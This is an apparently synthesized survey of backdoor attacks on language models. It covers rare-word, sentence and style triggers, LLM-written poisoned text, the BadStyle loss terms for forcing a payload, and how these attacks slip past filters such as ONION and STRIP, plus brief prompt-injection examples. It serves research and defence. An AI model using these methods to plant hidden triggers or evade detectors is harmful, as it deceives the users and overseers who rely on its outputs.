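# Long fluent filler text in backdoor and trigger-based attacks on language models

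## Triggers, filler text and how fluency is measured

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained a language model to show only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a word, a passage, a style of writing or some other condition. The payload is the behaviour it switches on, such as a wrong label or a line of insecure code. On other inputs a backdoored model performs much like a clean one, so a user who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it by trial and error.

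A trigger that never appears by accident has to be unusual, and unusual text is easy for a program to detect. One way around this is to hide the trigger in long, natural-sounding text, or to use such text as the trigger. This text is called filler, and it doesn't appear to request anything harmful. Attackers can also put filler around a payload, and can use it against models that have no backdoor.

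### Poisoned models, optimised prompts and planted instructions

An attacker usually plants a backdoor by adding poisoned samples to the training data, which are examples altered so that the model learns to link the trigger to the payload. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied a deliberately harmless backdoor in Gaperon, a family of English-French models. The developers trained Gaperon to switch from English to French or German, depending on which mock-Latin phrase is added to the prompt. The switch works up to 99% of the time.

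To make an optimised prompt, an attacker searches for input text that makes a model misbehave, without changing the model itself. Such a prompt is a form of what the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an adversarial example, an input modified to cause an error once the model is in use. For example, if a program sorts film reviews into positive and negative, a second program can try out extra words at the end of a negative review and keep those that push the score towards "positive", until the label flips. The search does not reward readable text, so the result tends to be gibberish.

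Prompt injection requires no training or search. The attacker writes an instruction into text that a model will read while doing something else, and the model follows it. NIST attributes the weakness to how applications join untrusted text to a trusted prompt, and calls the attack indirect prompt injection when the text comes from an outside resource such as a web page. In a benign example reported by the Daily Dot, a LinkedIn user put a request for a flan recipe in his profile, and a recruiter's AI tool included one in its email. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn recruitment spam becomes Olde English prose* describes another user who got recruiters' bots to write in Old English and address him as "My Lord".

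Long text can play three roles in these attacks, and a result about one may not apply to the others. It can be the trigger, where the model has learned to react to the passage itself. It can contain a short trigger, where the model reacts to a few words and the rest of the passage makes them look natural. A different passage containing the same words would then work equally well. It can also surround an instruction, as when a LinkedIn profile includes a request for a recipe among ordinary career details. This third use doesn't require a trained trigger, because the model only has to read the instruction and follow it.

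### Success, accuracy and accidents

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model gets right. An attacker wants both to be high, since the model's owner would notice a drop in normal performance. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example in which models answer questions about capital cities correctly unless a short phrase precedes the question, in which case they agree with whatever wrong city the user suggested. A working backdoor in these models has a success rate near 1.00, while clean accuracy stays at about 0.88.

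The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the full trigger that activate the backdoor anyway. Clean models also make mistakes, so neither this rate nor the success rate starts from zero. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a classifier with no backdoor assigned the attacker's label to about 6% of film reviews with a trigger sentence inserted.

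### Perplexity

The usual score for fluency is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives each a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Take the sentence "The dog chased the ball", count it as five tokens, and suppose that a model gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

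| Token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| dog | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| chased | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| ball | 0.20 | 1.609 |

The last column adds up to 11.513. Dividing by five gives 2.303, and the exponential of that is 10. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from ten equally likely candidates. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same quantity as the exponential of the cross-entropy, using probabilities from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model.

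Perplexity depends on the model used to compute it, so scores from different models are not comparable. It also measures fluency better than coherence. A passage that changes subject between well-formed sentences may score worse only at the points where the subject changes. Because perplexity is based on an average over tokens, predictable filler can also offset the effect of a few surprising tokens. Zhao and colleagues list grammatical errors and similarity to the original text as separate measures of how hard a poisoned sample is to detect.

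### Rare words and the ONION filter

Early attackers had good reasons to choose unusual triggers. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, note that a common word such as "the" would activate the backdoor on unrelated text, exposing the attack, and that later training on clean data would probably overwrite the link. They used five two-letter strings, including "cf" and "mn", each appearing fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books. Adding one "cf" to a scathing film review raised the model's confidence that the review was positive from 0.10% to 100%.

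ONION is a filter that turns this strangeness against the attacker. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, compute the perplexity p₀ of an incoming text with GPT-2, then delete each word in turn and compute the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The suspicion score of word i is the drop:

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the model. It needs no access to the training data, so it works on a model that someone else has already poisoned.

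Suppose "cf" is inserted after "dog" in the invented sentence. If "cf" has a probability of one in a million and the probability of "chased" falls to 0.01 because of the odd word before it, perplexity rises from 10 to about 89. Deleting "cf" brings it back to 10, which gives a score of 79. Deleting "dog" from the clean sentence leaves "The chased the ball", which is worse English. If "chased" has a probability of 0.0005 straight after "The" and the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises to about 21 and the score is −11.

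In the examples that Qi and colleagues print, the triggers "tq" and "mn" score 211 and 149, but "mb" scores 86.88, just below the 86.90 of "soccer" in an innocent review. Any threshold low enough to catch "mb" would also remove "soccer". In their test on short film reviews, ONION caught about 76% of trigger words, and only 56% of the words it removed from poisoned reviews were triggers. Removing ordinary words did little harm, because classifiers usually still work when a word is missing, and clean accuracy fell by about one point on average across the experiments. Missing a trigger was more serious, because the attack succeeded every time the trigger word survived, compared with 18% of the time when ONION had deleted it.

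Scoring the whole text is a cruder alternative, and it does badly on recent models. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that flags any input whose perplexity is far from the clean average. Against rare-word triggers in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the filter caught every poisoned question in one test set but also flagged 98.75% of the clean ones, so it was useless there.

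### Why a natural sentence is harder to filter

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, used a trigger with no strange words in it. They inserted the sentence "I watched this 3D movie last weekend" into negative film reviews and relabelled the reviews as positive. With 100 of the 10,000 training reviews (1%) poisoned, adding the sentence to a negative review made the model classify it as positive about 95% of the time. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's. They noted that a greeting, an address or a whole paragraph could also serve as the trigger.

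Deleting one word at a time reveals little about such a trigger. Each word fits its neighbours, so taking it out brings no large drop in perplexity. Yang and colleagues put the contrast into a bound, for a simple language model that looks only at pairs of adjacent words. If T is a text of m words, and T∖wⱼ is the text without word j, then

PPL(T∖wⱼ) ≤ C × [ TF(wⱼ) / p(wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁) ]^(1/(m−1)) × PPL(T)^(m/(m−1))

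TF(wⱼ) is the word's frequency in the model's training text, p(wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁) is the probability that its two neighbours appear side by side, and C is a constant close to 1. For an inserted "cf", the fraction is tiny because the word is rare and its neighbours were a normal pair before the attacker separated them, so deleting it must lower perplexity. For a word in its natural place, the fraction is much larger, and the bound allows perplexity to stay level or rise after deletion. The bound does not prove that perplexity will do so, and the argument for natural words therefore relies on experiments.

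In experiments, ONION mostly worked less well against sentence triggers than against rare words, though it still blocked some sentence attacks. On short film reviews, Qi and colleagues used it to cut the success rate of a rare-word attack on BERT, a widely used text classifier, from 100% to about 40%, but that of a fixed-sentence attack only to about 76%. On news articles, the sentence attack fell to 37% and the rare-word attack to 52%. Clumsy placement may explain part of ONION's success against sentences. Dai and Chen inserted their sentence at random when poisoning reviews, sometimes in the middle of another sentence, which makes the words around the insertion look out of place. Qi and colleagues expected ONION to be less effective against sentences written to suit their context, which language models can produce.

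In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the ONION defense left one attack on a news-classification task with a success rate of 26% to 50%, depending on the model, while two others stayed at 98% or above.

### Fragments that fire by accident

Unlike "cf", a natural sentence used as a trigger can resemble what people ordinarily write. Yang and colleagues trained a backdoor into BERT with the trigger "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". The full sentence activated the backdoor on 96% of reviews, but "I have watched this movie with my friends" also did so on 94%, and "I have watched this movie last weekend" on 93%. Reviewers often write sentences like these, so they could activate the backdoor by accident and get a visibly wrong result.

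To measure this, they took five plausible fragments of each trigger sentence, inserted each fragment into every test text that did not already have the attacker's label, and averaged the success rates. They also measured detection with a variant of ONION that flags the 10% of words whose deletion leaves the lowest perplexity. A rare word counts as detected if it is flagged, and a fixed sentence counts only if more than half of its words are flagged. The table gives their results in per cent for three datasets of reviews (IMDB, Amazon and Yelp) and two of abusive comments (Twitter and Jigsaw). The last column shows their own attack, which requires three separate words to appear together.

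| Dataset | Rare word detected | Fixed sentence detected | Fixed sentence, false triggers | Three-word combination, false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.96 | 0.04 | 63.85 | 8.35 |
| Amazon | 99.48 | 0.02 | 55.23 | 4.11 |
| Yelp | 98.28 | 0.01 | 72.02 | 5.50 |
| Twitter | 69.60 | 0.00 | 88.00 | 8.89 |
| Jigsaw | 70.36 | 1.16 | 99.23 | 10.27 |

The detection rule favors the fixed sentence, and on Twitter it almost guarantees a detection rate of zero. An average tweet in the dataset has 17 words and the trigger adds 10, so the filter flags about three words, but a detection requires six. IMDB reviews have about 230 words, so the filter can flag enough words to cover the whole sentence. The near-zero detection rate there is therefore evidence that the filter misses the trigger.

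The false trigger rates were measured only on reviews that contain a fragment, so a rate of 64% does not mean that the backdoor fires on 64% of ordinary reviews. How often it would fire in deployment depends on how often people write the fragments, which nobody measured. Rates for individual fragments also differed widely from the average. On IMDB, the five fragments ranged from 12% to 94%, and the two that mentioned the cinema had the lowest rates.

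A fragment of a trigger sentence can be enough to fire a backdoor. On Twitter data, four words of a ten-word trigger did so 99% of the time. To find out why, Yang and colleagues examined the model's attention weights, which show how much each word contributes to the output. In the backdoored model, nearly all the weight fell on the trigger sentence, and a fragment of it still drew a large share. A filter that deletes only a word or two of the trigger may therefore fail to stop the attack.

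The three-word attack prevents most accidental activations by adding training texts that contain only two of the three words and keep their correct labels. The three words together then act as the trigger, and the long sentence only contains them. Four differently worded sentences containing "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" each succeeded on about 96% of IMDB reviews. The combination can be less durable than a fixed sentence. After further training on clean IMDB reviews, a three-word version planted with Yelp data worked only 40% of the time, compared with 96% for the fixed sentence.

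Part of a trigger can still activate a backdoor in newer models, even when the trigger is not a natural sentence. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random subsets of a five-token trigger built around the word "DEPLOYMENT". A single token was enough about half the time in a small Gemma model, three or more were usually enough in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. They found no clear pattern by model size or training method. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that replacing the trained trigger with different words can also set off harmful responses. Activation by inexact triggers therefore seems to be common across many kinds of backdoor. It causes more accidental activations when the trigger is a natural sentence, because people write fragments of such sentences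 in ordinary text.

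## Trigger sentences written by early language models

Dai and Chen used one fixed sentence as their trigger, so it appeared word for word in every poisoned review. A language model can instead write a new sentence for each text, as two early experiments tried. In TrojanLM (2020), the attacker hides one or two chosen words in each generated sentence. In Hidden Backdoors (2021), the generated sentence is itself the trigger, whatever words it contains.

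Both experiments used GPT-2 or even weaker models to write the sentences, and they mostly targeted small models such as BERT. Their success rates are a poor guide to current models, but later attackers built on both ideas.

### How TrojanLM hides words in a sentence

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, considered an attacker who alters a pre-trained language model and offers it for download. A victim adds a small classifier, trains the combination on clean data, and gets the backdoor along with the model. The attacker doesn't know which classifier the victim will add, and needs only a small sample, such as 2.5%, of the data for the victim's task.

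The triggers were ordinary words. There were four single nouns, such as "noodles", and eight pairs, such as "frozen" and "forest". These words look out of place if the attacker drops them into a text at random, so TrojanLM needs a sentence that contains them and fits the text around it. A normal language model is bad at this because it writes from left to right. If the word w has to appear at position i, the probability of the sentence splits into two factors:

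p(w₁ … wₙ | wᵢ = w) = p(w₁ … wᵢ₋₁ | wᵢ = w) × p(wᵢ₊₁ … wₙ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁, w)

The first factor is the probability of an opening that leads up to a later word, and a left-to-right model cannot directly sample such an opening. The second factor is the probability of an ordinary continuation.

Zhang and colleagues solved this by retraining GPT-2 on two million pairs of neighboring sentences from web pages. Given one sentence of each pair as context and two to five words from the other, GPT-2 learned to produce the other sentence. Because the required words now came before the sentence, they could influence it from the beginning. In one example, the context is a remark about a popular Netflix series, the required words are "Alice" and "Bob", and the output is "Alice's boyfriend Bob is a great fit for this series."

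The generated sentences did not always read smoothly, because the generator used the text on only one side of the new sentence and some word pairs are hard to combine. Given the words "clear" and "potato" and a passage about the Super Bowl, it produced a quotation in which the quarterback John Elway talks about seeing "the potato in the uniform".

### Combining words with "and", "or" and "xor"

TrojanLM combines trigger words with a logical operator to limit accidental activation by ordinary words. With "and", the text must contain both words; with "or", at least one; and with "xor", exactly one. Zhang and colleagues tested mainly "and", ran a smaller test of "xor", and gave no results for "or".

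Poisoned samples that contain both trigger words are not enough to teach a model to react only when both appear, because it can fit them just as well by reacting to one word. The tested models largely reacted to single words. BERT correctly classified only 56% to 67% of comments containing one of the two words, and XLNet, a similar model from 2019, only 20% to 36%. Adding two clean texts for every poisoned one raised accuracy on these comments to between 94% and 99%. Each clean text kept its correct label and included a generated sentence with only one of the words.

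Yang and colleagues used the same technique for their three-word trigger. According to *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022), they deliberately drew the clean texts from both classes. If all the texts with a partial trigger had the same label, the model could learn the partial trigger as a second backdoor.

"Xor" was harder to learn. Its clean examples are texts with both words or neither. When the aim was to make harmless comments look toxic, BERT got at least 98% of these examples right and the attack succeeded about 86% of the time. When the aim was to make toxic comments look harmless, as someone trying to evade a filter would want, the attack succeeded 94% of the time, but BERT got only about 45% of the clean examples right. In question answering, the "xor" attack worked less than half the time.

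### What TrojanLM achieved

The main tests covered three tasks. In toxic-comment detection, the attack succeeded if the model gave the wrong label. In question answering, where the model picks an answer out of a passage, it succeeded if the model chose an answer from inside the trigger sentence. In text completion, it succeeded if GPT-2 continued a harmless prompt with toxic language. The ranges below cover the different triggers and, for two of the tasks, two ways the victim might train the model.

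| Task | Models | Attack success | Performance on clean inputs | Same measure, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | BERT, XLNet | 86–99% | AUC 0.979–0.983 | 0.984 |
| Question answering | BERT | 83–93% | 79.3–79.6% exact answers | 80.1% |
| Question answering | XLNet | 79–97% | 81.1–81.3% exact answers | 81.5% |
| Text completion | GPT-2 | 74–97% | perplexity 9.81–9.88 | 9.75 |

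AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. These losses on clean inputs are too small for a victim to notice.

Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. When the victim retrained the whole model rather than just the added classifier, the attack's success rate in toxic-comment detection fell by less than five percentage points. In text completion, it fell from at least 94% to between 74% and 80%.

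The attack was easier to notice when the attacker had no data from the victim's task. Zhang and colleagues planted a question-answering backdoor using news articles and tested it on Wikipedia passages. The backdoor succeeded at least 96% of the time, but the model gave exact answers to only 58% or 59% of clean questions, about 20 points below a clean model. A similar transfer from tweets to Wikipedia comments went better. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time or more, and the model was 91% accurate on clean comments.

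Hiding the trigger words in a sentence also made the attack stronger. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with scattering the words through the text at random. With random placement, the success rate for a single noun fell from 99% to 49% when the aim was to make harmless comments look toxic to BERT, and from about 99% to 71% when the aim was to make toxic comments look harmless. For word pairs, the gap was never more than about 12 percentage points, and there was sometimes no gap. They suggest that a whole sentence amplifies the trigger's effect.

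Another possible explanation, which the paper does not test, is that BERT learned to recognize GPT-2's sentences. The paper describes adding clean generated sentences only for word pairs. With a single noun, every generated sentence in the training data would then have carried the attacker's label, and its style would have predicted that label as well as the noun did. The Hidden Backdoors experiment later showed that BERT can learn such a signal.

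### Human ratings and defenses

Zhang and colleagues asked paid online raters to score the fluency of sentences from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. Sentences from TrojanLM's generator averaged 3.84, human-written sentences 3.77, and sentences from ordinary GPT-2 3.67, while human sentences with a few random changes averaged 2.81. For fit with the preceding sentence, the generator's sentences scored 3.54 and the real next sentences 2.98.

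These scores probably make the attack look better than it is. The test used only 20 sentence pairs, and the differences between the top three are small compared with the spread of individual ratings. More importantly, the words the generator had to include came from the real next sentence, so they already suited the context. Words chosen by an attacker may not suit the context, as in the potato example.

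In a second study, raters judged whether adding the trigger sentence would change their own answer. They said it would in 16% of toxicity cases and 21% of question-answering cases. Some of the attack's apparent successes may therefore come from a change in the text's meaning rather than from the backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted two defenses from image recognition. One of them, STRIP, mixes a suspect text with a clean one and checks how confident the model's prediction is. If the suspect text contains a trigger, the trigger should dominate the mixture and produce a confident prediction. A mixture of two ordinary texts should produce a less confident one. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, STRIP caught 66% to 95% of comments with scattered trigger words on BERT, but only 6% to 71% of those with generated sentences. On XLNet, however, it caught the generated sentences more often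 than the scattered words in four of six settings.

Neural Cleanse examines the model, so it needs no suspect text. Its language version searches for an artificial word that pushes inputs from one class into the other, then checks which real words are closest to it. In the BERT toxicity models, the ten closest words included the trigger words 75% to 81% of the time when the attacker had scattered them, and 19% to 31% of the time with TrojanLM. A search for one word can be expected to struggle with a trigger that needs two, but it also found only 25% of TrojanLM's single nouns, compared with 75% of the scattered ones. This is consistent with BERT having partly learned the sentence around the noun, although the experiment included only four such nouns.

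### When the generator's style is the trigger

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, used generated text as the trigger instead of chosen words. They had a language model write a continuation of each text they wanted to poison, then attached the attacker's label to the result. Each poisoned sample had a different ending. The endings shared only the generator that wrote them, and the attacker could later activate the backdoor with any new sentence from the same generator. Unlike TrojanLM's attacker, this one does not need to modify the model directly and can simply plant text where the victim collects training data.

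Li and colleagues generated trigger sentences with two models. The first was an LSTM, an older type of neural network, which they trained on text similar to the target data. They generated its sentences with beam search, which extends several candidate sentences at once and keeps the most probable ones. Phrases such as "i am not sure what you are doing" often recurred in the output. The second model was the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), which steers GPT-2 towards a topic such as science or religion. PPLM needs no extra training text and produces more natural sentences, but generating triggers for 0.05% of the translation data took almost 24 hours, compared with about six minutes for the LSTM.

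The toxic-comment experiment supports the claim that the generator's style was the trigger. The PPLM sentences used for training covered seven topics, including law, politics and space, while those used for testing were about the military or monsters. The backdoor still worked, so it did not depend on the topic.

For the second check, Li and colleagues replaced the generated endings with sentences by human commenters. When they drew these at random from a pool of 9,571, with 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with about 99% for LSTM sentences, so adding text to a comment was not enough by itself. When they cut the pool to 100 sentences, success rose to 98%, presumably because each sentence recurred often enough for BERT to memorize it.

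The experiments did not establish which feature of the generated sentences' style BERT picked up. These sentences repeated phrases somewhat more than human ones did and had a different average perplexity. Polite wording was not the signal, since some generated endings contained insults and still made BERT label a toxic comment harmless.

The attack worked on three tasks, including English-to-French translation and question answering. In translation, the attack succeeded if the output contained a false sentence about an election. In question answering, the generator wrote the question, and the attack succeeded if the model answered with a fixed phrase that the attacker had placed in the passage.

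| Task | Generator | Share of training data poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | LSTM | 1% (292 comments) | 99% |
| Toxic comments | PPLM | 3% (876 comments) | 97% |
| Translation | LSTM | 0.2% | above 92% |
| Translation | PPLM | about 0.5% | above 95% |
| Question answering | LSTM | 0.05% (50 questions) | 89–91% |
| Question answering | PPLM | 0.5% (421 questions) | 91–92% |

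In all three tasks, the backdoored models performed about as well on clean inputs as a clean model. The translation dataset has about 41 million sentence pairs, so even 0.5% is roughly 200,000 poisoned sentences.

The 91% success rate in question answering with 27 poisoned samples, reported in the paper's abstract, is for a separate attack that replaces letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets. The attack using generated questions required about 50 samples to reach a similar rate. It is also harder to use in practice, because a user would have to copy the attacker's question instead of asking their own.

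### Length, fluency and success

Li and colleagues tested the effect of length by capping PPLM's sentences at 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens, with 3% of the toxic-comment data poisoned. The attack's success rate rose with the cap until it reached 97% at 40 tokens, then stayed level. A longer sentence probably gives BERT more evidence of which generator wrote it, until it has enough. With a cap of 40, however, the average length was 17.3, slightly below the 18.9 of the original comments, so a filter for unusually long sentences would not have found the poisoned ones.

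Length mattered less in the other tasks. In translation, a length cap of 20 did slightly better than a cap of 10. In question answering with 421 poisoned questions, the attack succeeded 91.1% of the time with a cap of 10 and 92.2% with a cap of 50.

The evidence on fluency comes mainly from comparing the two generators. PPLM's sentences had the lowest perplexity, but PPLM needed 421 poisoned questions to reach the success rate that the LSTM reached with about 50. This suggests that the more closely generated text resembles human writing, the more examples a model needs to tell the two apart. However, the perplexity scores came from a GPT model, which favored PPLM because it is built on GPT-2. Low perplexity also did not guarantee good writing. Among the PPLM samples that Li and colleagues print, one ends in a string of quotation marks and another breaks off mid-sentence.

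Changing the width of the beam search gave mixed results. In toxic-comment detection, the LSTM did best when it kept only one candidate sentence, which Li and colleagues expected to be its least fluent setting. In translation, keeping ten candidates worked better than keeping one, and in question answering, neither setting was consistently better. Li and colleagues compared perplexity between generators but not between trigger lengths, so the experiment does not show whether longer triggers were more or less fluent.

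### What each attack reveals to a detector

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists TrojanLM under "combination triggers" and Hidden Backdoors under "input-unique" attacks. The difference matters for detection because TrojanLM hides its trigger in filler text, whereas Hidden Backdoors uses the filler itself as the trigger.

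TrojanLM's sentences vary, but its trigger words have to recur throughout the poisoned data. Someone who has that data can look for words that often appear with a suspicious label. The clean texts that contain only one word of a trigger pair make this harder, because each word then appears about as often with the correct label as with the attacker's. A defender would have to look for pairs instead. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, although only those that occur together in the data need checking. Once the model is in use, removing or replacing one word of an "and" pair should usually disable the trigger, but the word is hard to find because the sentence around it was written to fit it.

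Searching for recurring words would not expose the triggers in Hidden Backdoors, and deleting a word or two would leave most of their style intact. But BERT could learn to recognize LSTM sentences from 292 examples, so a defender with access to the same generator could train a detector to do the same. Li and colleagues propose a similar test, in which the defender feeds the model inputs with triggers of the suspected type and counts the unexpected outputs. They give no results for it, and it depends on the defender guessing the type of attack correctly.

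A style trigger also makes accidental activation a problem again, because anyone who uses the same generator for an innocent purpose might activate the backdoor. This would have been rare in 2021, when few people posted GPT-2 text, but it is a bigger drawback with a popular model. Li and colleagues did not measure how often innocent text from the same generator, or from a different one, set off the backdoor.

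*Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents NURA, an attack in which GPT-2 continues the input and the continuation serves as the trigger. Each continuation is supposed to work only on the text it was written for. To enforce this, the training data also includes correctly labeled texts with continuations borrowed from other texts. The attack succeeded about 94% of the time on three classification tasks. With a borrowed continuation, the model gave the correct label 82% to 91% of the time. The attacker must control the training, because NURA trains the generator and the classifier together.

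NURA's continuations made the texts more predictable. Average perplexity fell from 107 to 74 on news articles and from 359 to 140 on short film reviews. Zhou and colleagues then applied a filter that removes texts with high perplexity, set to keep about 95% of clean texts. It kept at least 98% of the poisoned texts, so it removed clean texts at a higher rate than poisoned ones. They did not try a filter for unusually low perplexity, which would have suited this attack better but might also remove formulaic human writing.

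ONION did little better, leaving attack success rates of 88% to 93%. Translating the text into Chinese and back, which rewords the whole passage, still left success rates of 80% to 84%, so part of what the classifier had learned did not depend on the exact wording. Later attackers used this more deliberately by having language models rewrite whole texts in a chosen style, as Cheng and colleagues describe.

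## Poisoned training text written by large language models

GPT-2 could add a passable sentence to an existing text. ChatGPT and later models can rewrite the whole text while keeping most of its meaning, so an attacker can use the writing style as the trigger instead of inserting text. A large model can also write thousands of different documents around one fixed trigger, which is useful for planting text in pretraining data, the huge collection of mostly web pages from which a model first learns language.

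### Rewriting attacks on text classifiers

In *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, Li, Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase training texts and gave the paraphrases the attacker's label. They didn't specify a style for the paraphrases in this attack, called BGMAttack. The trigger is ChatGPT's usual way of writing. The generator's style was also the trigger in Hidden Backdoors, but there the generated text followed the original instead of replacing it.

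With about 15% of the training data poisoned, BGMAttack succeeded against BERT 97% of the time on average across five datasets. It did best on long texts, succeeding more than 99% of the time on three sets of reviews averaging 148 tokens. On short film reviews, which average 19 tokens, it succeeded 90% of the time and lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 86%. Further training on clean data cut the success rate to 56% on the short reviews, but left it at 88% to 97% on the three longer sets. Length probably helped for the same reason it did in Hidden Backdoors.

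Poisoning 15% of a dataset is difficult for an attacker, and two later attacks needed far less. LLMBkd (2023) uses ChatGPT to write text in a named style, such as biblical English or tweets. EST-Bad, introduced in *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), hides a word in a generated sentence, as TrojanLM did. The attacker first finds a word that already pushes a clean classifier towards the attacker's label, such as "beautifully" for positive film reviews. ChatGPT then works the word into each text. The attacker also chooses which texts to poison, preferring those that the rewriting changes least.

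These attacks were compared with two older ones on short film reviews, with 0.3% of the training data, or about 20 reviews, poisoned. LanguageTool, an automatic checker, detected the grammar errors.

| Attack | Trigger | Perplexity | Grammar errors | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original reviews) | – | 296 | 3.75 | – |
| BadNL | Rare word | 847 | 3.85 | 52.8% |
| StyleBkd | Named style, from an older rewriting model | 153 | 0.65 | 27.3% |
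| BGMAttack | ChatGPT's usual style | 72 | 0.20 | 25.5% |
| LLMBkd | Named style, from ChatGPT | 67 | 0.45 | 85.1% |
| EST-Bad | Chosen word in ChatGPT's rewriting | 95 | 0.15 | 93.5% |

ChatGPT's versions are much more predictable than the reviews people wrote, and contain almost no grammar errors. As with NURA, a filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore remove genuine texts first. A filter that removes low-perplexity text would have little difference to detect in edited prose such as news articles, where the originals had a perplexity of 52 and the ChatGPT versions 42 to 46.

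LLMBkd succeeded more than three times as often as BGMAttack, although the two produced about equally fluent text, so fluency does not explain which attacks succeed. The named style LLMBkd uses is probably easier to learn from 20 examples than ChatGPT's default style, which BGMAttack uses. But LLMBkd also selects which texts to poison, so style may not explain the whole gap.

The attacker can also avoid wrong labels by poisoning only texts that already have the target label. This takes more poisoned texts, because the classifier can learn to predict those labels without the trigger. With 3% of the film reviews poisoned in this way, EST-Bad succeeded 94% of the time, LLMBkd 91% and BGMAttack 27%. Neither the STRIP defense nor CUBE, which groups the training texts by their internal representations and removes outliers, lowered any attack's success rate by more than about seven percentage points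 in either setting.

The results on abusive tweets probably overstate what rewriting can do. BGMAttack and LLMBkd both made the classifier label these tweets "non-toxic" more than 90% of the time, but Li, Zeng and colleagues point out that ChatGPT tends to remove insults when it rewrites a text. Some of the rewritten tweets may therefore no longer have been abusive, and "non-toxic" would have been the correct label for them.

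### How BadStyle ties a style to a payload

A backdoored chatbot has to write a long, useful answer that includes the payload, while a backdoored classifier only has to learn one label. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces BadStyle, an attack designed for chatbots.

In the imagined attack, a company downloads a model to summarize and answer support tickets. The attacker planted a backdoor in the model before publishing it, without knowing who would use it or for what. Later, the attacker sends the company a ticket containing a passage in the trigger style. The model's summary or draft reply then includes a sentence recommending the attacker's website, and staff may forward that text to customers or save it for reuse.

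Wei and colleagues tested two ways of planting the backdoor. In one, the attacker fine-tunes a small set of extra weights using LoRA, a method that needs little compute. In the other, the attacker leaves the weights alone and hides instructions in the model's configuration as a system prompt, which the model reads before the user's text. The prompt states the rule and gives examples. The second method assumes that the company can't see the prompt, which is a strong assumption for a downloaded model, since a careful user could inspect its files.

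A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters wrote the poisoned samples by rewording ordinary requests in one of six styles without changing what they asked for. The styles were Bible, Poetry, Shakespeare, Informal, Legal and Structure (which sets out a request as a series of logical steps). In the Bible style, a question about databases gains words such as "betwixt". The requests cover many subjects, so style is the main thing the poisoned samples share.

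Each poisoned sample pairs a rewritten request x̂ with a normal answer y, followed by the payload t. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token of the response equal weight. If the answer has 285 tokens and the payload 15, the payload is only 5% of the response, and a model can do well in training while rarely producing it. BadStyle therefore adds two terms to the training objective that cover only the L tokens of the payload:

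L_force = −(1/L) × Σ ln P(tₗ | x̂, y, t₁ … tₗ₋₁), averaged over poisoned samples

L_sup = −(1/L) × Σ ln[1 − P(tₗ | x, y, t₁ … tₗ₋₁)], averaged over clean samples

L_total = L_standard + λ_f × L_force + λ_s × L_sup

Training minimizes the total. The first term is large when the payload is unlikely after a request in the trigger style, and the second is large when the payload is likely after an ordinary request x. The two λ values weight the terms. If the model gives every payload token a probability of 0.5 in both cases, both terms are 0.69. If training raises the probability to 0.99 after styled requests and lowers it to 0.01 after ordinary ones, both terms fall to about 0.01. Each term averages over the payload alone, so a long answer cannot dilute it.

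### Success and false triggers

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four models on examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions, with a poisoning rate of 20%. On new Alpaca requests, the two extra terms raised the success rate of the six styles by about 30 percentage points on average. The average rise was 71 points on Llama 3.1, where the Structure style's success rate rose from 1.5% to 94%, and about 17 points across Mistral, Phi-4 and a DeepSeek model. The comparison adds both terms at once, so it does not show how much each contributes.

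They then tested the fine-tuned models on 200 customer support tickets, a kind of text not used in the poisoning. The table gives the range across the four models. The last column shows how many triggered tickets ONION flagged when it used either Mistral or Llama 3.1 to score the words. ONION also flagged 2% to 3% of clean tickets.

| Trigger | Attack success | False triggers | Flagged by ONION |
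|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 86.5–100% | 1–6.5% | 78.5–80% |
| Fixed sentence | 89.5–99.5% | 0–36.5% | 8–8.5% |
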